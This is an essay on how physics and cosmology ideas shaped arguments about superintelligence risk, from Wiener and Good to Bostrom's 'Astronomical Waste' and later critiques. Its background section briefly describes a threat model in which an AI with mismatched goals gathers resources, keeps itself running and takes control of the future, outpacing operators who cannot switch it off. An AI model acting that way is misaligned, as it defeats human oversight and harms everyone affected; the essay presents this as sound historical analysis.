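# How cosmology and physics framings shaped early arguments about superintelligence risk

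## Background: the physical ideas and the people who brought them to AI risk

Superintelligence usually means an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Mathematicians and philosophers have worried since at least the 1950s that such a system could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. Between 2000 and 2017, the people who argued this most forcefully often used ideas from physics. They wrote about entropy, galaxies receding out of reach, and the lack of any sign of alien civilizations, and they compared a self-improving machine to a nuclear chain reaction. Only a few of them were trained as physicists.

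A framing is a way of describing a problem that makes some inferences and priorities look more natural than others. Whether the cosmology and physics framings clarified the risk from AI or misdescribed it depends partly on the physics and partly on who used them and for what purpose.

### Entropy and usable energy

A hot stove in a cold kitchen can drive an engine. Once the stove and the kitchen reach the same temperature, all the energy is still there, but none of it can do work. Entropy measures how far this levelling has gone. In Ludwig Boltzmann's formula, S = k ln W, the entropy S of a system grows with W, the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside (k is a constant). Levelled-out states have enormously more such arrangements than orderly ones, so an isolated system whose parts move at random ends up in them, as the second law of thermodynamics describes.

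In the 1950s, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained the consequence of the second law of thermodynamics to lay readers. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he thought it highly probable that the whole universe would end in heat death, "one vast temperature equilibrium in which nothing really new ever happens". No usable energy would be left to drive any process. But the law applies to a closed system as a whole. Part of the system can gain order for a while by drawing on its surroundings, as the Earth does with light from the much hotter sun, and Wiener counted both organisms and machines as such parts. Negentropy is the order, or usable energy, that they draw on and that decreases as entropy rises.

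Wiener also discussed Maxwell's demon, the imaginary doorkeeper who sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to produce usable energy without expending any. Wiener pointed out that the demon has to see the molecules, and that at equilibrium the light in the box carries no information about where they are. Thermodynamics begins to bear on thinking machines here, because acquiring information takes usable energy.

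### How far anything can reach

Nothing travels faster than light, so any event can affect only a limited region. Its future light cone is all the places and times that a signal from it can reach. Its past light cone is all the places and times from which a signal could have reached it. In a static universe, an event's future light cone would eventually include any given galaxy.

The space between distant galaxies is expanding, and until the late 1990s most cosmologists expected gravity to be slowing the expansion. In 1998 two teams measuring exploding stars found that the distant ones were fainter, and therefore farther away, than they would be if the expansion were slowing. The expansion is speeding up, which creates a horizon. Light that leaves Earth tonight will never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 billion light years away, because the distance left to cover grows too fast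 for light to close it. The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that a probe leaving now could reach before expansion carries them out of range. It is smaller for slower probes, and it shrinks every year. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy in the reachable universe, counted as a resource.

If travel between stars is possible, ships from elsewhere could already have reached Earth. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a ship moving at one per cent of the speed of light could cross it in about ten million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years. Colleagues recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many places where intelligent life could arise and the absence of any sign of it. The economist Robin Hanson later coined the term "Great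 Filter" for whatever makes it extremely unlikely that dead matter gives rise to a civilisation that spreads through space.

Two hypothetical machines make the puzzle harder to explain. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds, so a single launch could in principle fill a galaxy. A Dyson sphere, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's output. Under the second law of thermodynamics, that energy must leave as waste heat, so a Dyson sphere would glow in the infrared. Astronomers can look for this glow, but they have not confirmed any Dyson spheres.

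### The warning itself

Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than humans at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The statistician I. J. Good called this runaway process an intelligence explosion. If the resulting system has goals that do not match human ones, it can be lethal. The Singularity Institute, a small research group in California, attributed the danger to "indifference, not malice", because human survival requires scarce resources and an AI may have other uses for them. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) names the two theses on which the argument later relied. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and keep itself running.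 So a system more capable than humans, with goals of its own, could take control of the future. The period's term for such a system was unfriendly AI. The argument draws on physics only for the premise that resources are finite.

Earlier warnings did not rely on cosmology either. Wiener had described the heat death of the universe to the general public, but he left it out of his 1960 paper on the risks of automation. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* starts from checkers programs that, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat the people who had programmed them. Such machines act faster than their operators can understand them, so the operators may learn too late that they should have switched them off. Because nobody can intervene partway through, the machine's goal has to be what its makers truly want, "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Wiener's examples were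 a bottle factory that bankrupts its owner by running at maximum output, and a war-gaming machine that wins on points but sacrifices national survival.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, likewise argued from the design of machines, though most of the paper is about how brains hold memory and meaning. Its famous passage borrows only the word "explosion" from physics. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Later admirers usually leave out this proviso, according to an article on Gizmodo, and it is missing from the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). Good (1962) was already concerned with control, and wanted a single machine oracle under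 the United Nations for fear that several would come into conflict.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) collected warnings from Samuel Butler in 1863 to Vernor Vinge in 1993. Its author was Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute at the time. Among the passages it quotes, only the one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, from 1988, appeals to cosmic dangers. Moravec granted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but he treated the cosmic dangers as a reason to hurry. He argued that a virus, an asteroid, the swelling sun or a black hole would sooner or later destroy a small culture, whereas one that grew fast enough had some chance of lasting forever.

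### A small circle

The people who used cosmology to argue for caution had mostly met on mailing lists. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. Their email list became a gathering place for transhumanists, who wanted to extend human capacities through technology. More's principles included "boundless expansion". Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, describes this history in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) and names Hanson and Anders Sandberg among the list's more thoughtful regulars. Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden when the list was active.

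Another regular was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. In September 1999, not yet twenty, Yudkowsky asked on a mailing list how the Extropy Institute and similar bodies had found their first funders and become nonprofits. Sandberg (1999) replied in *Re: History of ExI and Foresight?* with an account of a Swedish association that had also begun as a mailing list. The next year Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky and Sandberg were still debating AI futures, now online with More and Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the list.

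Bostrom pursued an academic career. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make transhumanism respectable in universities. In 2005 the technology writer James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, and according to the profile *The Misfit Prodigy* a small portion of it funded Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). For years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director, but it had many associates, several of whom had backgrounds in physics or astronomy. Hanson earned a physics degree at Irvine in 1981 and a master's at Chicago in 1984, and worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Milan Ćirković is an astronomer in Belgrade. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, co-wrote a 2005 paper in *Nature* with Bostrom.

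That paper shows what the circle did well. Observers always find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is poor evidence that planet-destroying accidents of nature are rare. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named this bias "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Bostrom and Tegmark avoided it by using the Earth's age. If such accidents were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, so they put the rate below about one per billion years. The bound also covers one human-made danger, a catastrophe set off by a particle accelerator, because cosmic rays produce similar collisions naturally. It does not apply to dangers that arise solely from new technology, such as AI.

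The same few people also edited one another's books and wrote on one another's blogs. Yudkowsky's forum *LessWrong* grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, an FHI group blog that later became Hanson's own, and Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. A cosmic image that appears in the work of Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky is therefore weak evidence that the three reached it independently. Much of the history also comes from insiders, and Sandberg says that the FHI report is neither unbiased nor complete.

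Physicists already had a public role warning about the end of the world before any of them took up AI. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) traces the study of human extinction to scientists of the 1940s, many of them from the atomic bomb project, who founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and its Doomsday Clock. By the 1980s, the planetary scientist Carl Sagan was warning television audiences about nuclear winter.

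### Timeline, 2000 to 2017

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute |
| 2003 | Bostrom publishes "Astronomical Waste", on the value lost while space colonisation waits; the astronomer Martin Rees publishes *Our Final Century* |
| 2005 | FHI opens at Oxford |
| 2006 | *Overcoming Bias* begins in November |
| 2008 | Bostrom and Ćirković edit *Global Catastrophic Risks* |
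| 2009 | Bostrom starts a book on existential risk, and its AI chapter outgrows it |
| 2011 | FHI holds its first conference on AI; a draft of *Superintelligence* circulates |
| 2012 | Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn launch a risk centre at Cambridge |
| 2013 | Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong publish "Eternity in Six Hours", on colonising other galaxies |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* appears; Stephen Hawking, Tegmark and two colleagues warn about AI in *The Independent* |
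| 2015 | The Future of Life Institute, with Tegmark as president, gathers AI researchers in Puerto Rico |
| 2017 | The same institute holds its Asilomar conference; FHI launches a programme on AI governance |

The wider public came to the subject late. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a newspaper database and found that the first British article to mention both subjects appeared in 2007, and that English-language coverage rose markedly only from about 2017. For most of these years, then, the cosmic arguments circulated among people who already took the subject seriously.

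### Three tests for a framing

A physical idea can add a premise that supports a new conclusion, or it can merely lend a tone. "Extropy" only lends a tone, since More and Morrow coined it as a metaphorical opposite of entropy and no conclusion about technology follows from it. Moravec's list of cosmic dangers does support a conclusion, that a culture which stays small will eventually die, and readers can dispute it.

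An inference drawn from physics may fail once the physics is stated exactly. The physicist Frank Tipler forecast that advanced civilisations might extract infinitely many computations from the energy of a collapsing universe, but *A History of Transhumanist Thought* notes that, according to current cosmology, the universe will expand forever. Entropy is a harder case because the word is so easily used outside physics. Wiener conceded in a footnote that one cannot expect an agreed definition of it for anything short of a closed, isolated system. An argument that applies entropy to a society or a set of values goes beyond thermodynamics and needs some other support.

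The hardest test to apply is whether priorities would differ without the cosmic framing, since nobody can rerun the period without the cosmology. Wiener and Good are the closest thing to a control group. Between them, they identified the problems of badly specified goals and machines too fast to supervise, and made the case for international control, without mentioning galaxies. Where a cosmic framing leads to the same advice, its effect must lie elsewhere, perhaps in how much weight people gave the advice or in who was willing to listen.

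## Heat death and the physical limits of computation

Wiener presented heat death as a fate that life could only postpone. A generation later, Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, calculated how much living things could think given a finite store of usable energy and unlimited time. He complained that the few earlier papers on the end of the universe had an apologetic or joking tone. Later arguments about computers, aliens and the losses from delay reused his method.

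### A budget for thought

Dyson assumed that life depends on structure and not on any particular material, so it could move from flesh into something colder and slower. He made this precise with the "biological scaling hypothesis," under which a copy of a creature with every energy halved, in surroundings at half the temperature, would have the same experiences at half the speed.

A colder creature thinks more slowly but uses less energy per thought. Dyson's formula for its power use is m = k f Q T², where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero. The factor f sets the pace at one moment of consciousness per second at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room. Q is the entropy the creature produces in each moment, about 10²³ bits for a person giving off 200 watts. Halving the temperature halves the number of moments per second and quarters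 the power, so each moment takes half as much energy.

This simple plan fails because, below a certain temperature, a creature produces waste heat faster than it can radiate it. The most power it can radiate falls with temperature as T³, while the heat it produces falls only as T². Dyson proposed hibernation, in which the creature thinks for a while, then sleeps while its radiator continues to shed heat. In Dyson's worked case, the temperature falls with time as t^(−3/8), and the share of time spent awake falls in the same proportion. Total thinking then grows without limit, as t^(1/4). Average power falls as t^(−9/8), fast enough that the energy used over all future time is finite. For a society as complex as the humanity of the 1970s, that total is roughly what the sun radiates in eight hours.

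The scheme works only if the universe goes on cooling forever. A universe whose expansion is accelerating stops cooling at about 3×10⁻³⁰ K, because its horizon emits faint radiation at that temperature. Krauss and Starkman worked out the consequences in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, soon after the supernova results of 1998. Keeping anything colder than the horizon takes a refrigerator, which uses energy. Each moment of thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, and a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of moments.

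Krauss and Starkman went further and argued that the hibernation scheme fails in any expanding universe. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. They also argued that a society that can collect only finite information can perform only finitely many distinct computations, after which it would just be reworking old data.

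In *The Beginning and the End* (2013), the philosopher Clément Vidal reports that Dyson accepted the point about acceleration but thought the core argument still holds if analog computers replace digital ones. The 1979 paper had already proposed an analog memory, the angle between two stars, which can be measured to more digits as the stars move apart.

These physical limits gave no one a reason to act. Krauss and Starkman put the deadline more than 10⁵⁰ years away and acknowledged that it might be of more philosophical than practical interest.

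### Ćirković's lesson about delay

Ćirković (2002), in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, argued that the deadline already affects what a civilisation should do. The paper describes a hypothetical civilisation whose astronomers believe that their universe will expand forever without accelerating. Its thinkers expect infinite time and resources, so they see no hurry. Then they learn, as astronomers on Earth did in 1998, that the expansion is accelerating. This means that more galaxies become unreachable over time and that the universe cannot cool below a minimum temperature. If the civilisation wants as many moments of conscious experience as possible, it should start colonising early.

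Ćirković also estimated how many potential lives are lost through delay. The stars of the Local Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, emit several trillion times as much light as the sun, nearly all of it into empty space. Ćirković supposed that a civilisation could use a tenth of this energy for computing, and divided the result by Dyson's figure for the complexity of a person. This gave an enormous number of lives per century. The paper opened an online symposium in June 2002 together with Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", which builds an ethical argument on a similar count, according to a notice by the journal's editor (Walker 2002, *Practical Cosmology Symposium*).

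The physics in this argument establishes only that resources are finite and shrink with time. The argument also depends on a wish to use all of them for experience. Ćirković thought it plausible that advanced civilisations would have that wish, but a reader who rejects it can accept all the cosmology and feel no urgency. Like Moravec, Ćirković also counted existential risk as a reason to hurry.

### Landauer's limit and the case for waiting

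Dyson's rule that colder thought is cheaper was a guess about living things. Computers have a better-founded version, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1. As Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains, the laws of motion never merge two different pasts into one, so the lost information has to go somewhere. Usually it goes into the random motion of molecules, which raises their entropy by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that takes at least this much energy:

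E = kT ln 2

The limit applies only to erasing information. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 or back loses no information, so it has no minimum energy requirement. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation in such reversible steps. But real machines make errors, and correcting them requires erasing information.

The cosmic background radiation is now at about 3 K. Erasing one bit at that temperature takes at least kT ln 2, or about 2.9×10⁻²³ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3.5×10²² erasures. If the universe cools to 3×10⁻³⁰ K, the minimum temperature set by the cosmological horizon, one joule will be enough for about 3.5×10⁵² erasures, an increase by a factor of 10³⁰.

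Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, based an answer to the Fermi paradox on this number. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the practice of sleeping through a hot summer, holds that old civilisations spread early, secured their raw materials, and are now dormant until the universe gets colder, about 1.4 trillion years from now. Using the mass of the Earth then would power more computation than burning the entire observable universe today. Sandberg had been discussing Dyson's paper on the transhumanists' mailing list since at least 1998.

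The hypothesis requires that civilisations much older than humanity exist, that they can expand, coordinate and hold their territory, that some of them choose to sleep, and that their sleep is nearly invisible. Sandberg and colleagues also showed that the practical gain would fall far short of 10³⁰. A computer warms itself, and one running close to the final temperature would need to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erased bit. They thought a machine at 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects rather than heat limit error correction. By Landauer's formula, the gain at 10⁻⁸ K is still large, at about 3×10⁸.

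The gain from waiting for a colder universe depends on a mistake. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) pointed out that Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to erase a bit only if the computer dumps the entropy into a large bath at temperature T, such as the background radiation. Erasure uses up negentropy, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit at any temperature.

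A civilisation with a hot rock and a cold rock can run an engine between them and use it to erase bits, putting the entropy into the cold rock, until both rocks are equally warm. The number of erasures depends on how far apart the two temperatures were at the start, not on the temperature of the sky. The civilisation loses nothing by doing this now, because it can still run an engine between the lukewarm rocks and a colder sky later. The present universe is full of such temperature differences, for example between stars and the cold gas and dust around them.

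Bennett and colleagues found that a civilisation benefits from waiting only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and evened out every difference within it. Until then, it would do better to keep collecting matter. Even inert matter could be useful as a container for background radiation, which would give the civilisation a new place to put entropy. They warned that their model is crude. The background radiation will thin out as well as cool, which might invalidate both their conclusions and those of Sandberg and colleagues.

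The objection does not change the calculation of 10³⁰, but it removes the advice to wait. Sandberg confirmed by email that the critics had summarised the argument fairly. Hanson, one of the critics, belonged to the same small circle as Sandberg, so the circle did test its own ideas about cosmology, with help from the physicist whose work on reversible computing both papers used. Both arguments still give a reason to gather matter early. This matches the instrumental convergence thesis but is not independent evidence for it, because Sandberg and colleagues assumed from the start that nearly all goals benefit from more resources.

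### The laptop and the nested shells

Landauer's limit concerns the energy needed to erase a bit, but physics also limits a computer's speed and memory. In 2000 Lloyd, an engineer at MIT, calculated these limits for an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and this time is shorter when the system has more energy. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If all the laptop's mass counts as energy, by E = mc², the limit is about 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second. A system with W distinguishable states can hold at most log₂ W bits, which for the laptop is about 10³¹ bits.

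A machine at these limits would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, and Lloyd compared its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take about 4×10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the sun. For ordinary solid matter, Lloyd gave a lower figure of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, compared with 10¹⁰ for laptops at the time. He cautioned that nobody can guarantee that computers will ever reach the limits.

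Transhumanists had meanwhile been designing computers on the scale of planets and stars. Some imagined a "Jupiter brain", a solid computer the size of a giant planet. Bradbury (1999) objected in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* that it would melt if it used all the power of a star, and would waste much of its energy pumping coolant. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) instead proposes a set of Dyson spheres nested like Russian dolls. The innermost shell computes with starlight, and each outer shell runs at a lower temperature on the waste heat of the one inside it. Bradbury agreed on the mailing list that a larger brain thinks more slowly, since signals between its parts travel no faster than light, and described the manuscript as "more a collection of notes" than a formal paper.

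### From "possible" to "coming"

These calculations support an argument that became common in warnings about AI. The argument is that no physical law forbids machines that compute better than brains, so people should expect or at least prepare for them. Lloyd wrote that "nothing in the laws of physics" forbids a computer that acts on 10²³ bits, and in 2014 Hawking, Tegmark and two colleagues made a similar point about brains in *The Independent*.

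The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the human brain is close to the best that matter can do. Dyson's estimate for a person is very generous because it counts the whole body's metabolism as thinking, yet it comes to only about 10²³ bits per second. Bits of entropy and logical operations are not quite the same, but the gap between a person and Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter is seventeen powers of ten, large enough to allow for considerable error. Brains also show that matter can be intelligent.

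The argument from physical limits is much weaker as a forecast. No physical law forbids a bridge from Ireland to Canada, but predicting one would require knowing about engineering, money and whether anyone wants it. A count of operations is also a poor measure of intelligence. In one of Lloyd's own examples, two heavy nuclei colliding in an accelerator perform about 10,000 operations on about 10,000 bits, but compute only their own collision. Turning a fast physical process into a mind requires finding the right program, and the speed limit doesn't indicate how hard that is.

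People attached dates to these limits by extending trends to very distant targets. Lloyd noted that computers would reach the ultimate laptop in 250 years if Moore's law (the doubling of computer performance about every two years) continued, which he thought highly unlikely. According to Big Think's *Why create a Matrioshka Brain*, Bradbury extended the trends of about 2000 and concluded that humans could build the first Matrioshka brain by 2250, with most of the silicon in Venus as raw material. Both calculations give the same year, although the machines have almost nothing in common. Neither helps predict when a machine might first outthink a person, which could happen at a minute fraction of either limit.

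The limits also don't determine what a machine would want. A kilogram of perfect computing matter could run any program, harmful or harmless. In all the work from Dyson to the aestivation dispute, goals are assumed: that life wants to last, that civilisations want more experience, that almost everyone wants more resources. Anyone arguing that superintelligence would be dangerous has to defend such an assumption on other grounds.

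Dan Roberts, a physicist who worked on black holes and then on AI, used the same kind of limit to argue for calm in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*. The essay, from about 2023, is on the website of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, where Roberts was then a fellow, and is an argument rather than a research result. Roberts objected that extreme scenarios rest on what is logically possible and don't account for what is physically possible. A growing pile of identical chips gains mass faster than width, so at some size it must collapse into a black hole. Roberts calculated that this happens at about 10³⁷ GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and concluded that an intelligence explosion has to stop somewhere.

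That is correct, but the bound is too high to exclude any scenario that worried Wiener or Good, whose fears required only a machine that outruns its operators. By Roberts's figures for the weight of a GPU server, turning the whole Earth into GPUs would yield about 4×10²³ of them. That is tens of trillions of times too few to form a black hole, but more than 10¹⁹ times as many as the roughly 10,000 that trained GPT-4. Roberts partly concedes the point, writing that the physical limits probably do not matter in practice if AI is a new technology, even an incredibly transformative one, and that they matter only to people who imagine an infinitely powerful god.

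The essay's economic limit is far closer. Training a leading model then took a computer that cost about $100 million, and Roberts assumed that each generation would need one ten times as expensive. At that rate, private companies could afford two or three more generations, up to "GPT-6 or 7", and the entire world economy could afford about five. OpenAI had released models named GPT-6 by the autumn of 2026, though a new version number need not mean a tenfold rise in cost. Roberts expected further progress to need new ideas beyond adding more chips. Neither the price of computers nor the black-hole limit shows how much new ideas could achieve with existing chips.

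## Astronomical waste: Bostrom's 2003 argument for safety over speed

Moravec and Ćirković thought that a finite, decaying universe gave humanity a reason to hurry. Bostrom started from the same cosmology but gave the opposite advice in "Astronomical Waste: The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development", a seven-page paper published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003. He first calculated how many lives humanity loses by delaying space colonisation, then argued that anyone who cares about these lives should put safety ahead of speed.

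### Counting the lost lives

In the 2003 paper, astronomical waste is the value lost because cosmic resources go unused while humanity waits to colonise space. Bostrom wanted a low estimate, so he counted stars and assumed only machines that engineers had already outlined. He did not use Ćirković's much larger figure because it relied on capturing energy in ways that no known technology allows.

The Virgo Supercluster, another name for the Local Supercluster, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore run this many minds:

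10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵

The whole supercluster could run 10¹³ × 10²⁵ = 10³⁸ minds. If each lives for a century, every century of delay prevents about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 3×10²⁸ per second.

Bostrom's figure for a single star is low compared with Landauer's limit. The sun gives off about 3.8×10²⁶ watts, enough at room temperature to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits per second, a hundred thousand times his number of operations.

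It is less certain that a simulated mind would have any experiences, so Bostrom repeated the calculation for ordinary human bodies. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³. A century has about 3×10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay loses the potential for more than 10¹³ lives. The two answers differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but Bostrom's argument depends only on both being enormous.

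Failing to create a happy person counts as a loss only on some moral views, such as the total view, which holds that adding happy lives makes the world better. The philosopher Derek Parfit had relied on a similar thought in 1984, arguing that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99 per cent, because it would also prevent all later lives. Bostrom thought that many views besides utilitarianism would count the waste as a huge loss, as long as they add up the welfare of different people and don't discount the future too steeply.

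### Why the sum favours safety

Colonising space sooner has value only if humanity colonises it at all, which an existential catastrophe would prevent. This condition qualifies the argument's apparent support for haste. Bringing colonisation forward by one second would add more than ten trillion lives, a gain no ordinary charity can match.

The comparison takes one line of algebra. Suppose that a colonised supercluster supports v lives per year and lasts for T years. A delay of d years loses v × d lives. Raising the chance of ever getting there by Δp gains Δp × v × T lives. The two are equal when

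d = Δp × T

If T is a billion years and Δp is one percentage point, d is 10 million years. Galaxies last for many billions of years, so Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. People can cause or prevent delays of years or decades. By this formula, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in 100 million.

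The number of lives, v, cancels out, so the choice between speed and safety would be the same for one small planet of happy people, provided that they lasted a billion years. The 10³⁸ lives matter only when someone compares either speed or safety with a cause such as malaria prevention. The argument takes the length of time from astronomy, and it depends on the assumption that a civilisation that survives its present dangers will last that long.

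The argument applies to existential risk of every kind, not just AI. The 2003 paper mentions a possible technological "singularity", but as something that might help people now alive to live long enough to enjoy the colonised universe. Others have used similar calculations to argue for detecting asteroids and preventing pandemics. To apply the argument to AI, one has to show that the risk from AI is a large part of the total and that people can reduce it. The case for that relies on claims about machines, such as the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, rather than on cosmology.

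### People who are already alive

In the last part of the 2003 paper, which people seldom quote, Bostrom considers a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short. Bostrom put the loss at about 40 years for each of the six billion people alive at the time. That loss is terrible, but it is of roughly the same order as the losses from poverty and disease, so existential risk no longer outweighs everything else.

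Speed also matters more on the person-affecting view. Bostrom thought it overconfident to give less than about a one per cent chance that some people now alive will benefit from space colonisation. They have to live long enough to see it, and more of them die of old age with each year of delay. When speed and safety conflict, someone who holds the total view should always choose safety, but someone who holds the person-affecting view has to weigh deaths from ageing against the chance of a catastrophe.

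More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, carried out this weighing for AI. The working paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumed, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

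(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. A second model allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk today is 50 per cent and research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of a little over nine years, until the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Under the 2003 trade-off, with a billion years at stake, another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, that remains true for about 170 years, if nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime.

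Further versions of the model add discounting of the future, caution about gambling with one's life, and faster safety research once researchers have the finished system to study. In most of them, the best policy is what Bostrom called "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

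Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) called Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a "striking evolution" in his thinking. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he found abhorrent. The change is smaller than these reactions suggest, because the 2003 paper had already described the choice that a person-affecting view presents. A footnote in the 2026 paper still cites the earlier one for the point that very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint, which also counts people who may never exist. When Bostrom posted the 2026 paper on a forum, an introductory note explained that the original plan had included an impersonal analysis, which "might never get done".

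Bostrom did change which analysis he chose to develop, and this greatly affects the advice. Two people can agree about the astronomy of the supercluster and the risk from AI, yet one will want to wait nine years and the other 170, because they disagree about whether it matters that possible people come to exist.

### From the cost of delay to the cost of extinction

The "waste" in Bostrom's title was the loss from delaying space colonisation, but later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss if colonisation never happens. Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Existential risk* quotes the 2003 paper's conclusion that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* cites the paper in one footnote as a case for reducing existential risk and in another as an example of trying to bring space settlement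 forward.

Bostrom's paper contributed to this shift, because once he had shown that realistic delays would waste almost nothing compared with extinction, there was little reason to keep discussing them. But the two meanings support different policies. Someone who opposes caution about AI because each year of waiting wastes trillions of lives is using the first step of Bostrom's argument and leaving out the second, that extinction would waste far more.

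*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) recommends a rule called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The paper also estimates the value of reducing existential risk without assuming space travel. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, they will live 10¹⁸ years in total, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives.

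This version of the argument seems not to need cosmology. Bostrom presented it as the conservative case and gave far larger numbers for a future in which humanity spreads through space. But it still assumes that humanity survives for a billion years, which is harder to defend if humanity is confined to one planet.

### How long a rescue lasts

The philosopher David Thorstad attacked this assumption in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He notes that a billion years is ten million centuries, each with its own dangers. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average existential risk per century must be below about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20 per cent for this century, about a hundred thousand times higher.

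A simple model in *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) shows how much this matters. Suppose that every century has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the entire future is worth only four centuries like the present one. Removing all of this century's risk gains at most one more century, because the next century is just as dangerous. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth five years of human existence, compared with 10 million years under the 2003 trade-off. Contrary to what most people expect, high estimates of the risk therefore weaken the case for reducing it.

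Thorstad also let the value of each century grow. If it grows as the square of time, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries, and cutting a 0.2 per cent risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000. Bostrom's future grows much faster than that, since a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. A jump of that size within a few centuries would make survival worth far more than any present-day charity, even at a constant 20 per cent risk. But it would not restore the 10 million years, because the trade-off between safety and speed depends on how long the civilisation lasts, not on how many lives it contains.

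The best defence is that the present is unusually dangerous. Carl Sagan called it a "time of perils", which a civilisation either fails to survive or leaves behind for good. In Thorstad's model, if the risk of 20 per cent per century lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the risk drops to 0.01 per cent instead, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts for 50 centuries, the value falls to a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably not survive the period even if this century's risk is cut.

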